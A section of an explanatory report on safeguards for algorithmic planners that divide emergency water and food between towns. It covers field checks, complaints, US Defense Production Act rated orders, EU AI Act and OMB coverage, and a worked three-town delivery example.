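An agency's approval step can also have no real effect. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the example of a ride-hailing platform where human oversight exists formally, but an algorithm sets drivers' pay in practice and appeals rarely change the result. A relief agency could test for this problem by adding faulty plans to training exercises and counting how many its staff reject.

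### Field checks and complaints

Plans and delivery records usually end at a warehouse or distribution point, so someone has to check whether the supplies reached households. Suppose an agency supplies 50 sites and five of them have received nothing. If it visits 10 sites at random, the chance of finding at least one of the five is 69 per cent. With 20 visits, the chance rises to 93 per cent.

These figures assume that every site is equally likely to get a visit. If inspectors choose sites they can reach in a day and the five neglected ones are behind a landslide, the chance of visiting one of them is zero. Phone calls or a drone can help check sites inspectors can't reach, though calls require a working phone network.

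Complaint channels can reveal mistakes that no inspector was looking for. The Core Humanitarian Standard, a chapter of Sphere's online handbook, includes a commitment that people affected by a crisis should have safe and responsive ways to complain. That commitment would apply to someone like the Rohingya man with the outdated biometric record.

Complaints can also help catch errors in the recipient list, which an optimiser takes as given. According to Mukherjee, WFP uses AI to compare photographs in its records and remove duplicates. Mukherjee quotes the agency's chief data officer as saying that human checking is slow and prone to error. Removing real duplicates leaves more food for others. But if the software mistook two people in C for one, the recorded need there would fall by one person's ration, and the person left off the list might be the only one to notice.

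The number of complaints is a poor guide to need. People in town A can ring a hotline while town C has no signal, so an agency that prioritised towns by number of complaints would favour A. A complaint also achieves little if the person who answers the phone can't change the next delivery. The agency needs to set a deadline for replies and name someone who can add a person or a town to the delivery plan.

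### Priority orders for emergency cargo

A government can also use the law to put emergency cargo ahead of commercial contracts. The US Defense Production Act, in force since 1950, lets the government direct private companies to meet national defence needs, a term that includes emergency preparedness. FEMA says its rules under the act have two components. Priorities determine which orders a company must fill first, and allocations control how materials, services and facilities are distributed.

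A buyer with the necessary authority marks an order with one of two ratings, DO or the higher DX. Under eCFR's *Emergency Management Priorities and Allocations System* (2020), a company must generally accept a rated order and fill it before unrated orders if necessary to meet the delivery date. It can't use ordinary customers' existing bookings as a reason to refuse. It must also place rated orders with its own suppliers for the items it needs, so the priority passes down the supply chain.

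An optimiser treats a rated order as a constraint. If a carrier accepts a rated order to deliver 20 loads to C, its plan must include those loads, however long the trip takes. The cheapest plan that delivers all 100 loads then sends 60 to A, 20 to B and 20 to C.

The rating does not help a town for which nobody has placed an order, and it does not rank orders by human need. When a company can't fill all the equally rated orders received on the same day, it must accept those with the earliest delivery dates first. An order for A due on Monday would come before one for C due on Tuesday, even if C had no water. Each order must also state a specific delivery date, so "immediately" or "as soon as possible" is not enough. If the company can't meet that date, it must reject the order and offer the earliest date it can manage.

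Speed is also a concern because a company normally has 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 to answer a DX order. An order for emergency preparedness can set a shorter limit.

Authority is also divided between departments. The system in this regulation covers only health and medical resources for responding to COVID-19. Agriculture has authority over food, Transportation over civil transportation, and Defense over water resources. FEMA can place rated orders for industrial resources under a separate system, and lists emergency preparedness, response and recovery among the eligible programmes. Industrial resources do not include food, water resources or civil transportation, so an official who wanted a truckload of food for C might need authority from two other departments. Congress also has to renew most of the act's powers periodically, and an agency that relies on them should check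 that they are still in force.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Point 5(d) of its Annex III covers systems that evaluate emergency calls, dispatch emergency first response services such as police, firefighters and medical aid, or decide which of them to send first.

It is unclear whether this entry covers relief supplies. The act does not define emergency first response services, and the European Commission leaves each member state to designate them in its own law. As a guide, the Commission's draft guidelines cite a definition in EU telecommunications law, which covers state-recognised services that give immediate help when life, health, property or the environment is at direct risk. Under the draft guidelines, ambulance services, operation centres for disaster information, and organisations that provide search, rescue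 and evacuation may also qualify.

A civil protection agency that takes water to a cut-off town could fit this description if its country recognises it as an emergency service. A supermarket chain or parcel carrier doing the same work is much less likely to fit it.

None of the examples for this entry in the European Commission's *Essential Services* concerns a planner that divides food or water between towns, so they don't settle whether such a planner counts as high-risk. A system that recommends how to allocate staff against a wildfire is high-risk, even though people make the decision, but one that only forecasts disasters is not. A tool that interprets weather data to help prioritise resources such as flood-prevention devices falls within the entry, but is exempt if it does only preparatory work and human analysts and a commander confirm the result.

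This exemption relies heavily on human confirmation. Research on automation bias suggests that the commander may confirm nearly everything when under pressure. The exempt tool could then have as much influence as one that the act regulates.

Two other entries come close to applying. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to decide whether individuals qualify for essential benefits and services. The European Commission treats a tool that divides limited home-care hours among eligible people as high-risk under this entry. A local authority's program for ranking households for water deliveries might therefore count too, but one that only divides truckloads between towns doesn't assess individuals. The Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* describes the other entry, which covers safety components in systems such as road traffic and the water supply.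 A program that sends out trucks is unlikely to be a safety component of the water network.

A conventional optimiser may also not legally count as an AI system. The Commission's separate guidelines on that definition exclude some mathematical optimisation software. The act could therefore fail to cover a plain linear programme, even though it might cover a reinforcement-learning planner that made the same mistake.

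The rules for the uses listed in Annex III, including all of these entries, apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. In 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates, partly because technical standards were late. By October 2026 only one standard, on quality management, was ready.

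Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that high-risk systems already in use before the relevant date come under the act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Additional rules apply to systems that public authorities use. A company that installs a planner before December 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore avoid the act's duties for years.

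Even where the act applies, it does not set a minimum delivery for C. Its requirements are meant to ensure that a system works as intended and is accurate, safe and free from discrimination. A planner that only minimises cost does work as its designer intended, so whether the act protects C would depend largely on whether the people testing the system and managing its risks checked what happens to C.

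### US federal rules on high-impact AI

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) sets rules for US federal agencies' own use of AI. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies. The memorandum requires minimum risk practices for "high-impact" AI. If an agency can't reduce the risks properly, it must stop using the system.

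As ML Strategies (2025) summarises it, the definition includes AI whose output is the basis for decisions about human health and safety, among other subjects. A program that decided where FEMA sent drinking water would probably qualify. According to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, the required practices include testing before deployment, ongoing monitoring, human oversight and public accountability, and agencies had 365 days to document compliance.

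Agencies can waive these practices, but they must publish each waiver with a justification, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. Journalists and members of Congress can then question a waiver, though probably not within the few days that matter after an earthquake.

The memorandum covers AI that agencies develop, use or acquire, or that others use on their behalf. It would apply to a contractor that ran a planner for FEMA, but not to a carrier that used its own software for its own customers. It also excludes the governments of US territories, and so would not cover a planner that Puerto Rico's government ran itself. Vought states that the memorandum creates no rights or obligations for the public, so residents of C could not use it to demand a delivery.

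An administration can also replace these rules without Congress. Friedler and Selbst (2026), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace the Biden and Trump administrations' memoranda to the same decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics. Both memoranda require minimum risk practices before an agency can use AI, so the basic approach has survived one change of administration.

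### The Logistics Cluster and sector policies

Several agencies can leave out the same town, each assuming that another will serve it. The Logistics Cluster, a coordination group led by WFP, is well placed to notice this. It was set up after UN-led reforms in 2005 and brings together humanitarian organisations and national authorities. It also sends logistics staff to emergencies and shares information on roads, ports and other infrastructure.

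Suppose two agencies each run the three-town plan from their own depots. If they report only totals, the cluster sees that 200 loads were delivered. If they report by town, it sees that A received 120 loads, B received 80 and C received none. The cluster can then ask one of the agencies to change its plan, but it only coordinates and can't command an independent charity's trucks.

Agencies have also adopted their own principles for AI. The UN system's chief executives endorsed ten ethical principles in 2022, including fairness and human oversight, and the International Committee of the Red Cross published an AI policy in 2024. Such general principles support a check on who gets left out, but someone still has to turn them into tests and thresholds for a particular depot. The International Rescue Committee's *How the IRC is using AI to reach more people in crisis* reports AI in use across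 20 projects, so applying such principles is already a considerable task.

| Rule | Who has to follow it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Rated orders under the Defense Production Act | Companies that receive one | Binding, with some grounds for rejection |
| EU AI Act, Annex III uses | Providers and users of covered systems | Binding from 2 December 2027 |
| US memorandum on high-impact AI | Federal agencies | Binding on agencies, with possible waivers |
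| An agency's own AI policy | Its staff, and contractors if their contracts say so | Internal |
| Sphere and the Core Humanitarian Standard | Organisations that adopt them | Voluntary, unless a contract or donor requires them |

A donor can make voluntary standards more effective by writing them into a grant. For example, the grant could require an agency to report deliveries by town and explain any fill rate below 30 per cent. These requirements should also apply to subcontractors, because the company that plans the trucks may have no direct agreement with the donor.

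### Checking the 60, 40 and 0 plan

The table applies the safeguards to the original three-town example, with correct need data.

| Safeguard | When it acts | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Replay with longer roads | Before the software goes into use | Reveals the fault while there is time to change the objective |
| Survival minimum of 12 loads per town | While the solver runs | Changes the plan to 60, 28 and 12 |
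| Rated order for 20 loads to C | While the solver runs | Changes the plan to 60, 20 and 20 |
| Emergency rules | When a disaster is declared | Can prevent the plan if the declaration comes before the trucks leave |
| Alarm on planned fill rates | Before the trucks leave | Flags C at 0 per cent |
| Human approval | Before the trucks leave | Stops the plan if the approver notices C and refuses |
| Field checks and complaints | After deliveries | Can change only later deliveries |

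The table leaves out the EU and US rules because they require testing and oversight but do not require supplies to be divided in any particular way. Where these rules apply, they could lead an agency to adopt the first safeguard or the last two before the trucks leave.

Only the survival minimum and the rated order can change the plan without anyone noticing a problem that day, and both depend on someone having acted earlier. The alarm and the approval step need a person to respond. A round trip to C takes the whole 12-hour shift, so a truck must leave at the start of the shift to get back on time.

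Suppose the 40 trucks serve A first. They leave with 40 loads and return after two hours, when 60 loads are still in the depot. If a manager notices the mistake at that point, 20 trucks can go to C and the other 20 can make two trips each to B. The towns then get 40, 40 and 20 loads, and the drivers from C finish two hours late.

If nobody notices, 20 trucks make a second trip to A and the other 20 go to B. After four hours, the trucks from A are back and the depot has 20 loads left. Sending those to C would give A, B and C 60, 20 and 20 loads, but the water would arrive 10 hours into the shift and the drivers would return four hours late. If the trucks take those loads to B instead, the depot is empty and C has to wait for new stock.
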